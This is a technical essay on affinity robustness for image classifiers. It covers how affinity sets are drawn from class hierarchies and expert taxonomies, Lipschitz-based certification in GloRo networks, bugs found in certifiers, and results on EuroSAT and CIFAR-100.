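Domestic cat and wildcat join under "cat", and cat joins big cat under "feline". Making affinity sets from this tree requires choosing where to cut it. A low cut gives sets of five, two and six classes and keeps leopard with jaguar, but it separates the cougar from the lion, though a cougar looks much like a lioness. Only a cut at "feline" puts those two together, and the resulting set of 13 classes lets an attacker change a prediction from Persian cat to tiger.

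Things with related names are not always similar. Dong and colleagues list "car" as an example of a superclass, with freight car and taxi as members. A freight car is a railway wagon, so the two seem to share an English word more than an appearance or use.

### Groups made for the purpose

Where a dataset has no suitable tree, researchers can draw one. *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* supplies its own trees for the 19 street-scene classes of Cityscapes and the 59 classes of PASCAL-Context, and uses the official tree for the 171 classes of COCO-Stuff. In the Cityscapes tree, bus belongs to "vehicle" and vehicle to "dynamic obstacle". Higher up, building and person both fall under "obstacle". The paper also counted which classes the network's predictions fluctuated between on unstable pixels, using 40 images per dataset, and building and person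 were among the most frequent combinations. Judged by the consequences of confusing them, grouping the two as "obstacle" is reasonable for a car that must not drive into either, but poor for a car that has to predict what will happen next, because a person may step into the road.

When no list of groups is available, Wang and colleagues train an ordinary classifier and derive the groups from the weights of its last layer, which contains one vector for each class. Agglomerative clustering merges the classes with the closest vectors, then merges the resulting clusters in the same way until a single tree contains every class. The split at the root separates the two most dissimilar groups.

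On CIFAR-10 this worked nicely. The four vehicles went to one side and the six animals to the other. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small grey pictures of clothing, the groups were:

- T-shirt/top, pullover, coat
- trouser, dress, sandal, shirt, sneaker, bag, ankle boot

The shirt was grouped with the sandal and the bag, not with the garments it most resembles. If these groups were used as affinity sets, a change of label from shirt to sandal would be acceptable, but a change from shirt to T-shirt would not. Wang and colleagues don't explain the grouping. Last-layer weights may reflect what helps the network tell classes apart, and training may have pushed the weights for shirt away from those for T-shirt, pullover and coat because the pictures are so similar. Whatever the cause, the classes with the closest weights are evidently not always the ones that look most alike.

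One could instead cluster the classes by how often a model confuses them. That would measure similarity of appearance more directly, at least as the model represents it, but the model's frequent errors would then count as acceptable. If a model often mistook pedestrians for cars, for example, the two classes would end up in the same affinity set.

The newest source is a language model. For datasets other than ImageNet, Dong and colleagues ask ChatGPT-4o for a hierarchy of the dataset's classes, which takes a few seconds, and then check the suggested superclasses by hand against domain knowledge and existing literature. Their printed tree for CIFAR-10 has the same top split between vehicles and animals as the clustering of Wang and colleagues, but the lower groups differ. Clustering put airplane with ship, perhaps because both appear against large areas of blue, while the language model put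 them in separate groups for air and water vehicles. The model also divided the animals into domestic (cat, dog) and wild (bird, deer, frog, horse). Horse is an odd member of the wild group, and the manual review did not correct it. The more serious problem for an affinity set is that this grouping would allow a horse to turn into a frog but not into a dog.

Dong and colleagues use the hierarchy to train models, not to define tolerable errors, so placing a class such as horse in the wrong superclass does little harm. When they replaced ChatGPT-4o with LLaMA-2 or Claude-2 as the source of the superclasses, average accuracy under a strong attack changed by less than one percentage point. The choice of language model could matter more for affinity sets, because moving one class changes what the certificate guarantees.

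They also had language models propose several trees over the same classes, up to ten, and trained on all of them together. Suppose a second CIFAR-10 tree separated mammals from birds and amphibians. Someone choosing affinity sets could accept any group that appears in either tree, so that a horse may be confused with other wild animals or with other mammals. Or they could accept only groupings on which both trees agree. The horse would then be grouped only with the deer, which it does resemble. Requiring agreement is more cautious, and in this case it also corrects for the horse's odd placement among the wild animals.

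### How experts group skin lesions

Dermatologists have much more reason than the makers of CIFAR-100 to care how classes are grouped, but their taxonomies still differ from one another in their top-level categories.

*Prediction of skin disease using a new cytological taxonomy* describes a tree of 1,000 diseases. Dermatologists started with individual diseases and merged them by organic or cellular similarity until everything was connected. The top level has three groups: diseases of the keratinocytes, which make up most of the outer skin, diseases of the melanocytes, which produce pigment, and diseases of neither cell type. The tree separates benign from malignant lower down; "malignant melanocytic lesions", for example, is one level below the top. The tree in *Neural Networks-Based On-Site Dermatologic Diagnosis through Hyperspectral Epidermal Images* reverses this order, first dividing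 lesions into benign and malignant, and then dividing each of those into melanocytic and epidermal.

The same four boxes can illustrate both arrangements, with one familiar lesion in each:

| | Melanocytic | Epidermal |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | ordinary mole | seborrhoeic keratosis |
| Malignant | melanoma | squamous cell carcinoma |

Cutting a tree of classes at the top puts mole and melanoma in one set if the tree splits first by cell type, but in separate sets if it splits first into benign and malignant. Only the second tree is defensible for an app that advises people whether to see a doctor. Classes can also look alike when they differ in both cell type and malignancy. Seborrhoeic keratosis is benign and arises from a different type of cell than melanoma, yet doctors sometimes cut out a keratosis to make sure that it isn't a melanoma.

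Some schemes grade the risk more finely. MPATH-Dx, a scheme for reporting biopsies of pigmented lesions, sorts diagnoses into five classes by perceived risk of progression. *Scale-Aware Transformers for Diagnosing Melanocytic Lesions* applied it to 240 biopsy images, after three experienced dermatopathologists had agreed on the diagnoses through a modified Delphi process. In a Delphi process, experts give their judgements in rounds and see a summary of the group's answers before revising their own. The study merged the two lowest classes, partly because the risk was extremely low in both and partly because there were too few samples. Only the low risk is a reason to tolerate confusing the two classes, and the merged label doesn't show why they were merged.

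MPATH-Dx separates melanoma in situ, early invasive melanoma and more advanced melanoma. A pathologist needs those distinctions, but the app's user needs to see a doctor in all three cases. So even people who agree to group diseases by consequences can need different sets for the same diseases, because they make different decisions. *DERM12345*, a dataset with 40 subclasses, separates benign lesions with a high risk of being or becoming malignant from other benign lesions, a distinction that a plain division into benign and malignant would lose.

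Panels can also decide the taxonomy itself. The labels in *The SLICE-3D dataset* follow a consensus taxonomy of skin tumours that dermatology experts developed through a Delphi process. Many of its images are labelled only "Benign", a branch in the taxonomy's first layer. Most of the benign lesions were never biopsied, so a finer answer for those images could not be checked. Image quality can also limit how fine the categories are. *A protocol for annotation of total body photography for machine learning* has 14 diagnostic categories, chosen to suit photographs with a lower resolution than close-ups of single lesions.

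The best case for an affinity set in this literature comes from *Variability in the Histopathological Diagnosis of Non-Melanocytic Lesions Excised to Exclude Melanoma*. Several benign growths, including solar lentigo and seborrhoeic keratosis, lie on a spectrum, and pathologists cannot always tell them apart. One proposal is to call them all "benign keratoses", which makes sense as a group because they look alike and none is cancer. The paper also warns that an oversimplified classification might keep learning algorithms from finding something new about the diseases. Affinity sets largely avoid this problem because the model still learns the fine classes and can answer "solar lentigo" whenever that answer is stable.

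*Assessment of a Diagnostic Classification System for Management of Lesions* discusses another idea, from Adamson and Welch, which is to show each lesion to a panel of pathologists and sort lesions into those that all call benign, those that all call malignant, and those on which they disagree. This sorts individual lesions, so it doesn't produce affinity sets directly, but it could provide evidence for them by showing which diagnoses experts cannot tell apart.

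All these experts were grouping diseases for diagnosis or for training data. Nothing in the descriptions suggests that anyone asked them which confusions they would accept from a model under attack, so whoever uses a taxonomy as a collection of affinity sets still has to make that judgement.

### Disjoint, nested and overlapping sets

Disjoint groups, such as the CIFAR-100 superclasses, are the simplest shape. But if they allow a class to be confused with two others, they must also allow those two to be confused with each other. Suppose a driver's assistant may confuse speed limits that differ by 10. Allowing 30 with 40 and 40 with 50 puts all three in one group, which also allows 30 with 50. Applying the same rule to the rest of the scale puts every speed limit into one group.

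Overlapping sets can group neighbouring classes without also grouping those further apart. Speed limits, for example, can form the pairs {30, 40}, {40, 50}, {50, 60} and so on, so 40 belongs to two sets but 30 and 50 never share one. The pairs of steering advisories that Leino and Fredrikson use for ACAS Xu overlap in the same way. They are also the clearest case of grouping by action, because neighbouring advisories turn the aircraft by similar amounts.

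Nested levels raise a different problem, because a larger set makes the smaller sets inside it redundant. If the collection contains {oak, maple, willow, palm, pine}, all plants, and all living things, then any group of trees also fits inside "living things". Levels are useful only if something else depends on them. *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* reports the level it certified for each pixel, and allows each class only one parent. Wang and colleagues give the levels different radii, with a larger radius between vehicles and animals than between kinds of vehicle.

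Permitting a set also permits all its subsets, so any set contained in another set in the collection is redundant. However, permitting every pair in a group does not by itself permit the whole group.

Suppose a photograph scores 5.0 for oak, 4.9 for maple, 4.8 for willow and 2.0 for the next class, and permitted changes can shift each score by up to 0.5. Any of the three trees can come first, so neither the top-1 nor the top-2 set is stable, and the smallest stable set is {oak, maple, willow}. The photograph passes if that triple is an affinity set. It fails if the affinity sets are the pairs {oak, maple}, {maple, willow} and {oak, willow}, even though these allow confusion between any two of the trees. A botanist might have good reason to prefer the pairs, for example if one quick test can decide between two candidates but not among three. People most easily state their judgements as a list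 of tolerable pairs, but such a list doesn't determine the affinity sets.

### The EuroSAT sets

The most complex sets in the 2021 paper are for EuroSAT, which contains 64-by-64-pixel satellite images in ten land-use classes. Each image has one label, but a road may run through farmland, cross a river or pass near houses. At this resolution, a highway and a river can also be hard to tell apart. Leino and Fredrikson took highway and river images that an ordinary certified network rejected and examined the small sets of classes that a network trained for relaxed top-3 robustness could guarantee for them. In these sets, highway often appeared with a crop or with residential buildings, and river often appeared with highway.

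From this they designed one affinity set for each class $c$:

$$S_c = \{c, \text{highway}, \text{river}\}.$$

The set for forest is {forest, highway, river}, the set for pasture is {pasture, highway, river}, and the other six classes besides highway and river follow the same pattern. When $c$ is highway or river, the formula gives only {highway, river}, which is redundant because all eight triples contain it.

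The ten classes make 45 pairs, and these sets permit confusion within 17 of them: highway with river, and each of those two with each of the other eight classes. They exclude the remaining 28, such as forest with pasture. Highway and river each share a set with every other class, so nobody can promise, before seeing an image, that a certified highway or river will never be mistaken for a forest, a lake or a factory.

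The guarantee for any one certified picture is much narrower, because its stable set must fit inside a single triple. An attacker can therefore produce at most three answers, all of which the stable set lists. If the stable set is {highway, forest}, for example, no permitted change can produce "lake".

Affinity robustness keeps forest and pasture separate even though their affinity sets overlap through highway. Suppose one certified picture has forest as its top class, another has pasture, and the two are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart. Their midpoint then lies in both balls, so both stable sets are also top-$k$ sets of the midpoint. Top-$k$ sets are nested, so the larger of the two contains both forest and pasture. But that larger set must fit inside an affinity set, and no affinity set contains both classes. The pictures must therefore be more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, as they would be under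 local robustness.

Set containment gives a weaker separation when sets overlap. For example, suppose a forest picture and a pasture picture are $1.5\varepsilon$ apart, and the prediction on the straight line from the first to the second is forest for the first $0.4\varepsilon$, highway up to $1.1\varepsilon$, and pasture beyond that. Along this line, the ball around the forest picture contains only forest and highway, and the ball around the pasture picture contains only highway and pasture. Neither picture violates containment, though they are less than $2\varepsilon$ apart. Containment guarantees only that they are more than $\varepsilon$ apart, because otherwise the pasture picture would lie in the ball around the forest picture.

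A second design also allows annual crop and permanent crop to be grouped, since they often look alike. It is unclear from the description whether they form a separate pair or join highway and river in a set of four. This would matter for a road through a field whose crop is hard to identify, because {highway, annual crop, permanent crop} fits inside the set of four but not inside the pair or any of the triples.

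Both designs came from inspecting a model's failures, and the highway pictures that prompted them were in the test set. The reasoning about mixed land use is sensible on its own, but it would have been cleaner to choose the sets using pictures outside the test set.

### Tolerance in one direction

Membership in an affinity set is symmetric, but many mistakes are tolerable in only one direction. Mistaking an edible mushroom for a poisonous one wastes a meal, while the opposite mistake may kill. A car that reads a speed limit of 40 as 30 drives slowly, while one that reads 30 as 40 breaks the law. A certificate may allow both mistakes if the two classes share an affinity set, and it rules out both if they don't.

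The definition does not link a set to a picture's original class, though the notation $S_c$ can be misread as a list of what a picture of class $c$ may turn into. The forest set can apply to a picture first classified as highway just as well as to one first classified as forest.

A system can restore some of the lost distinction between dangerous and harmless mistakes through what it shows its user. If it displays the whole stable set, "edible or poisonous", a sensible forager throws the mushroom away, and the dangerous mistake becomes harmless. If it displays only the top class, an attacker may be able to make it display "edible". A cost matrix can express the distinction in the requirement itself, because it has separate entries for mistaking a poisonous mushroom for an edible one and for the reverse.

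## Certifying the property with a bound on how fast scores change

Leino and Fredrikson certify affinity robustness using an upper limit on how fast the scores can change as the input changes, so they don't have to search the ball of permitted changes. If the difference between two scores can't shrink by more than 1 within the radius, a class that leads another by 1.2 stays ahead of it under any permitted change.

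### Speed limits for scores

A function $h$ has Lipschitz constant $K$ if, for any two inputs,

$$|h(x) - h(x')| \le K\,\|x - x'\|.$$

Just as a car that never exceeds 100 km/h can't get more than 50 km away in half an hour, a score with constant 7 can't change by more than 0.7 when the input moves by 0.1. The constant holds for all inputs, so a developer can compute it once after training and reuse it for every photograph.

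Predictions depend on differences between scores. Suppose the leopard and jaguar scores each have constant 7. In the worst case, a move of 0.1 lowers one by 0.7 and raises the other by 0.7, so leopard would need a lead of more than 1.4 to be safe. But both scores probably respond to spots and fur, and tend to rise and fall together. Leino and colleagues therefore get a tighter certificate by limiting the difference directly. Let $K_{ji}$ be an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of $f_j - f_i$. If

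$$f_j(x) - f_i(x) > \varepsilon K_{ji},$$

then class $j$ outscores class $i$ throughout the ball. The right-hand side, $\varepsilon K_{ji}$, is the allowance for that pair. A prediction is locally robust if the predicted class leads every other class by more than the allowance.

### The rejection class as a score

The networks of Leino and colleagues, which they call GloRo networks (for "globally robust"), express this check as the score of the extra class $\bot$. If $j$ is the predicted class,

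$$f_\bot(x) = \max_{i \ne j}\{f_i(x) + \varepsilon K_{ji}\}.$$

The network adds each rival's allowance to that rival's score. If the predicted class still has the highest score, no rival can score higher than it within the radius. Otherwise $\bot$ has the highest score and the network rejects the input.

Suppose a photograph scores 5.0 for leopard, 4.6 for jaguar, 2.0 for lion and 1.5 for sofa, and the allowance is 1 for every pair of classes. Adding the allowance raises jaguar's score to 5.6, which is higher than leopard's 5.0. The network therefore rejects the photograph, even though jaguar is the only class that might outscore leopard.

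### Margins for a group of classes

The affinity version, which Leino and Fredrikson describe in their supplement, changes only the rejection score. For a given $k$, it takes each class $j$ in the top-$k$ set and measures its lead over the strongest outsider, after every outsider has received its head start:

$$m_j^k(x) = \min_{i \notin F^k(x)} \big( f_j(x) - f_i(x) - \varepsilon K_{ji} \big).$$

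The margin of the whole set is that of its weakest member:

$$m^k(x) = \min_{j \in F^k(x)} m_j^k(x).$$

If this is positive, no outsider can overtake any member, so the top-$k$ set is stable. Members never have to beat each other. The affinity sets come in at the next step. Let $A_x$ be the collection of those $k$ whose top-$k$ set fits inside an affinity set. The network considers only these and keeps the largest margin among them:

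$$m(\mathcal{S}, x) = \max_{k \in A_x} m^k(x).$$

The rejection score is the highest ordinary score minus this margin:

$$g_\bot(x) = \max_i f_i(x) - m(\mathcal{S}, x).$$

For the photograph above, let the affinity sets be {leopard, jaguar, lion} and {sofa}.

| $k$ | Top-$k$ set | Closest comparison | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {leopard} | leopard 5.0, jaguar 4.6 + 1 | $-0.6$ |
| 2 | {leopard, jaguar} | jaguar 4.6, lion 2.0 + 1 | 1.6 |
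| 3 | {leopard, jaguar, lion} | lion 2.0, sofa 1.5 + 1 | $-0.5$ |

All three sets fit inside the big-cat set. The largest margin is 1.6, so the rejection score is 5.0 − 1.6 = 3.4. Leopard's score of 5.0 is higher than that, so the network can report {leopard, jaguar} as its robust prediction set.

If we swap the scores of jaguar and sofa, sofa comes second with 4.6. The three margins stay the same, because they depend only on the score values. But no affinity set contains both leopard and sofa, which rules out every top-$k$ set with $k \geq 2$. That leaves $k = 1$, with its margin of −0.6. The rejection score becomes 5.6, and the network rejects the photograph.

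When all pairs have the same allowance, a top-$k$ set is stable if the gap between the $k$th score and the next one exceeds that allowance. For the original photograph, the gaps are 0.4, 2.6 and 0.5, and only the 2.6 gap below jaguar is larger than 1.

### Why an accepted input is affinity robust

Suppose the network does not reject $x$. Then the highest ordinary score exceeds $g_\bot(x)$. Since $g_\bot(x)$ is that same score minus $m(\mathcal{S}, x)$, the margin must be positive. So there is some number $k^*$ whose top-$k^*$ set fits inside an affinity set $S^*$ and for which

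$$f_j(x) - f_i(x) > \varepsilon K_{ji}$$

for every class $j$ in the top-$k^*$ set and every class $i$ outside it.

For any $x'$ within the radius, the difference $f_j - f_i$ can fall by at most $\varepsilon K_{ji}$ from $x$ to $x'$, so it stays positive. All $k^*$ members therefore outscore all outsiders at $x'$ too, and the same classes fill the top $k^*$ places. These classes are contained in $S^*$, so the input is affinity robust, with the same $k$ for the whole ball.

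Once the constants are known, the check needs only the scores that the network computes anyway, so it is much faster than a solver. On ACAS Xu, the drone collision-avoidance task, Gopinath and colleagues' solver took 7.6 hours on average for each point it settled, and it ran out of time after 12 hours on another 16% of points. An affinity GloRo network certifies a whole batch of inputs in milliseconds. The comparison somewhat favours the GloRo network, because Gopinath and colleagues were trying to find the size of the safe region around each point, which is more work than checking one fixed radius. They also analysed existing networks, whereas Leino and Fredrikson trained theirs to be easy to certify.

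### A direct test for set containment

The same inequality gives a test for set containment, the weaker property that every prediction within the radius stays inside one affinity set. Choose an affinity set $S$ and a class $j$ in it, and check whether

$$f_j(x) - f_i(x) > \varepsilon K_{ji} \quad \text{for every } i \notin S.$$

If so, class $j$ outscores every class outside $S$ throughout the ball, so no class outside $S$ can have the top score there. Other classes may outscore $j$, but they must belong to $S$. The input passes if some choice of $S$ and $j$ works. Leino and Fredrikson do not use this test, but their networks already compute everything it needs.

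Every input that an affinity GloRo network accepts also passes this test. If the network accepts an input, some top-$k$ set inside $S$ has a positive margin, so each class in that top-$k$ set outscores every class outside it by more than the allowance. The classes outside the top-$k$ set include every class outside $S$, so any class in the top-$k$ set can serve as $j$.

The direct test also accepts some inputs that the affinity network rejects. Suppose a photograph scores 5.0 for leopard, 4.6 for jaguar, 3.8 for sofa and 1.0 for lion, again with an allowance of 1. The set {leopard} has a margin of −0.6, and {leopard, jaguar} has a margin of −0.2 because sofa's score plus the allowance is 4.8. Larger top-$k$ sets contain sofa, so the affinity network rejects the photograph. But the direct test accepts it because leopard's 5.0 is above 4.8. An attacker may be able to move sofa into second place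 but can't move it into first.

With equal allowances, affinity robustness requires a single gap above the first outsider to exceed the allowance, while containment only requires the sum of the gaps down to the first outsider to exceed it. Here the gaps are 0.4 and 0.8, for a total of 1.2.

The test also shows which answers remain possible. Leopard leads both sofa and lion by more than 1, so neither can be the prediction. The system could therefore correctly output "leopard or jaguar", though it could not guarantee that these two classes always have the two highest scores.

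When pairs have different allowances, the best choice of $j$ may be a class other than the predicted one. For example, jaguar might lead sofa by less than leopard does and still pass the test where leopard fails, if the difference between the jaguar and sofa scores changes more slowly than the difference between the leopard and sofa scores. The test can still fail to certify inputs that satisfy containment, because different classes may outscore the outsiders in different parts of the ball.

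### Training

These tests are useless on ordinarily trained networks. Leino and colleagues found that such networks had a verified-robust accuracy of 0.0% on every dataset they tried, because the bounds on the networks' Lipschitz constants were several orders of magnitude larger than those for GloRo networks.

GloRo training treats $\bot$ as one more class that is never the correct label. The usual classification loss then penalises the network whenever the rejection score is high. Training lowers the rejection score both by widening the leads between scores and by making the scores change more slowly.

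An affinity network is trained with the same loss, using the new rejection score. Because this score contains a maximum over $k$, training strengthens whichever permitted top-$k$ set is closest to passing. If leopard and jaguar are hard to separate, the network can instead widen the gap between their scores and those of the classes ranked below them. Training still favors ranking the true class first, since the loss includes the ordinary class scores as before.

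Leino and Fredrikson used this plain loss for their affinity networks on the EuroSAT satellite images. For the CIFAR-100 superclasses, they used a loss with two parts. One part rewards correct answers, and the other penalises the difference between the network's output with and without the rejection class. They raised the weight of the second part from 0.01 at the start of training to 1.2 by the middle.

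A network's scores may change slowly near one photograph and quickly near another, so a single global bound on their rate of change can be looser than a separate local bound around each input. For strict local robustness, Leino and colleagues prove that if a network can certify a finite set of points using local bounds, some network makes the same predictions on those points and certifies them all using one global bound. They do not prove that training will find that network.

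### A bound built layer by layer

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a deep network is impractical, so certifiers multiply bounds for its layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix and then applies a simple function that never moves two points further apart, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. The matrix can increase the distance between two points by at most a factor of its spectral norm, which is the largest factor by which it can stretch any vector.

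Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, spell out how this yields a constant for each pair of classes. The last layer has one row of weights $w_j$ for each class, and the difference between two scores depends only on the difference between their rows. For a network with matrices $W_1, \dots, W_n$,

$$K_{ji} \le \|w_j - w_i\| \cdot \|W_1\| \cdots \|W_{n-1}\|.$$

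Classes with similar rows therefore get small allowances. The benefit is limited, because similar rows also produce similar scores, so the lead of one class over the other is small too.

The product is often too large because the layers may not all stretch the same change as much as they can. For example, one layer might double horizontal distances and halve vertical ones, and the next might do the reverse. Together they change nothing, so the true constant is 1, but each matrix has norm 2, so the bound is 4. With ten such pairs, the bound exceeds a million and the true constant is still 1.

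Leino and colleagues measured how much this matters in trained GloRo networks. They searched for pairs of inputs between which the scores changed as fast as possible, which gives a lower bound on the true constant. This lower bound was 83% of the upper bound on MNIST, about 70% on CIFAR-10 and 47% on Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. If the true constant on CIFAR-10 were as low as the lower bound, using it would have let them certify about 64% of test images correctly instead of 58%. An affinity network with an overestimated constant likewise rejects inputs it could safely accept.

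Better scores can matter as much as a better bound. *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* (2023) describes ideal scores for strict robustness, in which the predicted class's score is the input's distance from the decision boundary and every other class's score is zero. With these scores, the Lipschitz test certifies every robust input. They would be useless for affinity robustness, though, because all the other classes tie, so there is no meaningful second place.

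### The trouble with "or"

Bound propagation, another family of certification methods, starts with the range of values each pixel can take and computes the resulting ranges layer by layer through the network. This suits local robustness, where the conditions are joined by "and". For example, the score for leopard must be higher than the score for jaguar, and for lion, and for sofa. Affinity robustness instead joins its conditions with "or", so it holds if {leopard} is stable, or {leopard, jaguar}, or {leopard, jaguar, lion}.

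Leino and Fredrikson expect bound propagation to take more computation than their own method, because it would need several passes through the network to check several values of $k$, while theirs computes the scores once and compares them in different ways. They also see no obvious loss function for training with bound propagation, since the loss would have to let the network select $k$. The same problem applies to the loss often used for networks with a built-in Lipschitz limit, which requires the true class to lead by a fixed margin. GloRo training avoids this difficulty because the maximum over $k$ is already part of the rejection score.

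The containment test is much easier to fit into existing tools when the affinity sets don't overlap. If a photograph's top class is leopard, only the big-cat set applies. Leopard's score then has to be higher than the score of every class outside that set, such as sofa or truck. The comparisons are the usual ones without jaguar and lion.

### Flaws in the certifiers

Code that implements a correct theorem can still have bugs. Tobler and colleagues got the published GloRo code to certify an ordinary, fragile network. They repeatedly halved the weights in the second-to-last layer and doubled those in the last. This left the network's behaviour unchanged but exposed a bug in how the code calculated Lipschitz constants. On MNIST at a radius of 1.58, the code reported a verified-robust accuracy of 98.42%, but Tobler and colleagues constructed adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of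 the 10,000 test images. A separate bug made the code certify any input whose scores were all equal, even though such a prediction is about as uncertain as possible.

A subtler problem is that the power method, which estimates a spectral norm by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix, approaches the true norm from below. Stopping it early therefore gives a constant that is too small, so the certificate overstates the network's robustness. Leino and Fredrikson also used this method for their affinity networks, with two steps per batch during training, and ran it to convergence before evaluation. Tobler and colleagues replaced it with Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above, and used a program verifier to check their certifier's code.

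Even that certifier assumed that the network computes with exact numbers, but real hardware rounds them. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, searched for certified test images that rounding makes unsafe. He found none in normally trained networks at the usual radii. Acting as an attacker who controls the weights, he then added a huge constant inside the network and cancelled it one layer later, so that rounding errors swamped the small true scores. Accuracy on MNIST barely changed, but 24 of the 9,549 certificates were false. On CIFAR-10, 7.9% were false. Murray's own certifier adds an allowance for rounding and still takes only milliseconds per input. An affinity certifier could add the same allowance to each of its comparisons.

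### Lipschitz certification in 2025 and 2026

Newer networks avoid much of the looseness in the layer-by-layer bound by using orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without stretching them. Every layer then has norm 1, and so does the product. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, scaled this design up to two billion parameters. They keep the matrices orthogonal throughout training and combine information from neighbouring parts of an image by shifting some of the values sideways, which also preserves distances. Their best results at each radius, under strict local robustness, are:

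| Dataset | $L_2$ radius | Accuracy | Verified-robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 36/255 | 63.6% | 55.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 36/255 | 45.5% | 35.0% |
| ImageNet | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The two CIFAR results depend on additional training images from a generative model. Without them, the best figure for CIFAR-100 is 44.1%, still well above the 28.1% reached at the same radius by the strict GloRo network that Leino and Fredrikson trained in 2021.

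Despite these gains, the ImageNet network at the smaller radius classifies 15.8% of the test images correctly but can't certify them. Affinity sets could recover some of those, perhaps a good share because so many of the classes are dog breeds, but Hu and colleagues do not report which rival classes prevent certification. Their training method also works against affinity sets because its loss, EMMA, enforces the full radius mainly against the closest rival, as Brau and colleagues explain. For a leopard that rival is often jaguar, so training concentrates on a separation that an affinity set would make unnecessary.

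*A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023) still described a noticeable gap in accuracy between Lipschitz methods and randomized smoothing, which derives certificates from noisy copies of the input. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) counts both among the leading methods for $L_2$ changes. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) extends the Lipschitz approach to labelling every pixel of an image. The approach has made less progress with transformers, the architecture behind language models. Their attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

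No later work combining affinity sets with Lipschitz certificates has come to light. The inventors returned to the strict property, which defines robustness by the single predicted class. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) use this definition in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, a defence of the field that Fredrikson co-wrote, and *LipNeXt* uses it too. The 2023 paper also concedes that practitioners have not widely adopted certified defences of any kind, so the neglect of affinity sets is part of a broader pattern.

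There is little technical obstacle. If a network's scores, as a vector, have Lipschitz constant 1, the allowance is $\sqrt{2}\,\varepsilon$ for every pair, or about 0.2 at a radius of 36/255. (Leino and Fredrikson's supplement gives it as $\varepsilon$, but one score can rise while another falls, and Brau and colleagues' theorem includes the factor $\sqrt{2}$.) Checking affinity robustness then means sorting the scores and looking for a gap of more than 0.2 before the first class that doesn't belong. Anyone with such a network's scores on the ImageNet test images could count how many rejected photographs would pass, without retraining the network.

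## What the relaxation gained in certified experiments

The measured gains from affinity robustness come from the 2021 paper that introduced it, in which Leino and Fredrikson trained GloRo networks, which reject any input they cannot certify, for three guarantees: strict local robustness, relaxed top-K robustness and affinity robustness. On images they used an $L_2$ radius of 0.141, or 36/255. A change of that size, spread evenly over a EuroSAT satellite picture, shifts each colour value by about a third of one brightness level.

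The networks for EuroSAT and CIFAR-100 were small, with two convolutional layers followed by two dense layers of 256 units. The results are averages over ten training runs, except for the strict Tiny-ImageNet figures, which come from an earlier paper. The runs varied too little for chance to explain gaps of four or five percentage points.

In the table below, VRA and accuracy are measured under each network's own guarantee, so an affinity network's figures are affinity VRA and affinity accuracy. The "certified but wrong" column is 100% minus the VRA and the rejection rate.

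| Dataset | Guarantee | VRA | Rejected | Certified but wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | strict | 74.9% | 20.4% | 4.7% | 86.2% |
| EuroSAT | affinity, highway and river | 79.8% | 17.0% | 3.2% | 91.7% |
| EuroSAT | affinity, highway, river and crops | 81.9% | 15.1% | 3.0% | 93.0% |
| EuroSAT | relaxed top-3 | 90.8% | 7.3% | 1.9% | 98.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | strict | 28.1% | 64.0% | 7.9% | 47.3% |
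| CIFAR-100 | affinity, superclasses | 32.3% | 59.9% | 7.8% | 52.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | relaxed top-5 | 36.0% | 56.2% | 7.8% | 70.6% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | strict | 21.0% | 63.9% | 15.1% | 34.6% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | relaxed top-5 | 27.7% | 44.7% | 27.6% | 53.7% |

On EuroSAT, the first affinity design lets any class be confused with highway and river, and the second also lets the two crop classes be grouped. The first raised VRA by 4.9 points and the second by 7.0. Relaxed top-3 robustness raised it by 15.9 points, but it accepts any stable set of up to three classes. The first affinity design achieved almost a third of that gain while permitting only eight of the 120 triples that ten classes can form.

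Highways account for part of the difference. The strict network rejected 39% of the highway pictures in the test set, and the relaxed top-3 network certified 72% of those rejected pictures. Leino and Fredrikson designed the affinity sets after looking at such pictures, so the EuroSAT gains may be slightly overstated.

The CIFAR-100 result is cleaner because the superclasses came with the dataset. Using them raised VRA by 4.2 points, a little over half the gain from relaxed top-5 robustness. But the affinity network still rejected six out of ten images, only slightly fewer than without the relaxation.

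Leino and Fredrikson trained no affinity network on Tiny-ImageNet, but their results there show that a drop in the rejection rate can overstate the gain in VRA. The relaxed network's rejection rate was 19 percentage points lower than the strict one's, but its VRA was less than 7 points higher. The other 12 or so points were images given a stable set that doesn't contain the true class. The share of accepted images that the network got right fell from 58% for the strict network to 50% for the relaxed one, even though the relaxed network could name up to five classes. Training may be partly responsible, because the weight on the loss term that discourages rejection was 10, compared with 1.2 on the other two datasets.

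### Sets that fit a superclass unprompted

The relaxed top-5 network for CIFAR-100 received no information about superclasses, but for 78% of the images it certified, all the classes in the robust prediction set belonged to the same superclass. Leino and Fredrikson present this as a sign that networks' predictions tend to follow the hierarchy without supervision.

However, a one-class set always fits inside a superclass, and the paper doesn't report the larger sets separately. Its other figures allow a rough correction. About 80% of certified images had a stable one-class set, and 24% had stable sets of more than one size, so at least 56% had only a one-class set. Of the remaining 44%, at most half (22% of all certified images) had sets that fit inside a superclass.

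Leino and Fredrikson's supplement allows a more direct check, because it includes a random sample of 54 sets with at least two classes, all from correctly classified images. Of these, 32 (59%) fit within a single superclass. The finding therefore holds in a weaker form, since 59% is well below 78% but far above the 4% chance that two randomly picked classes share a superclass.

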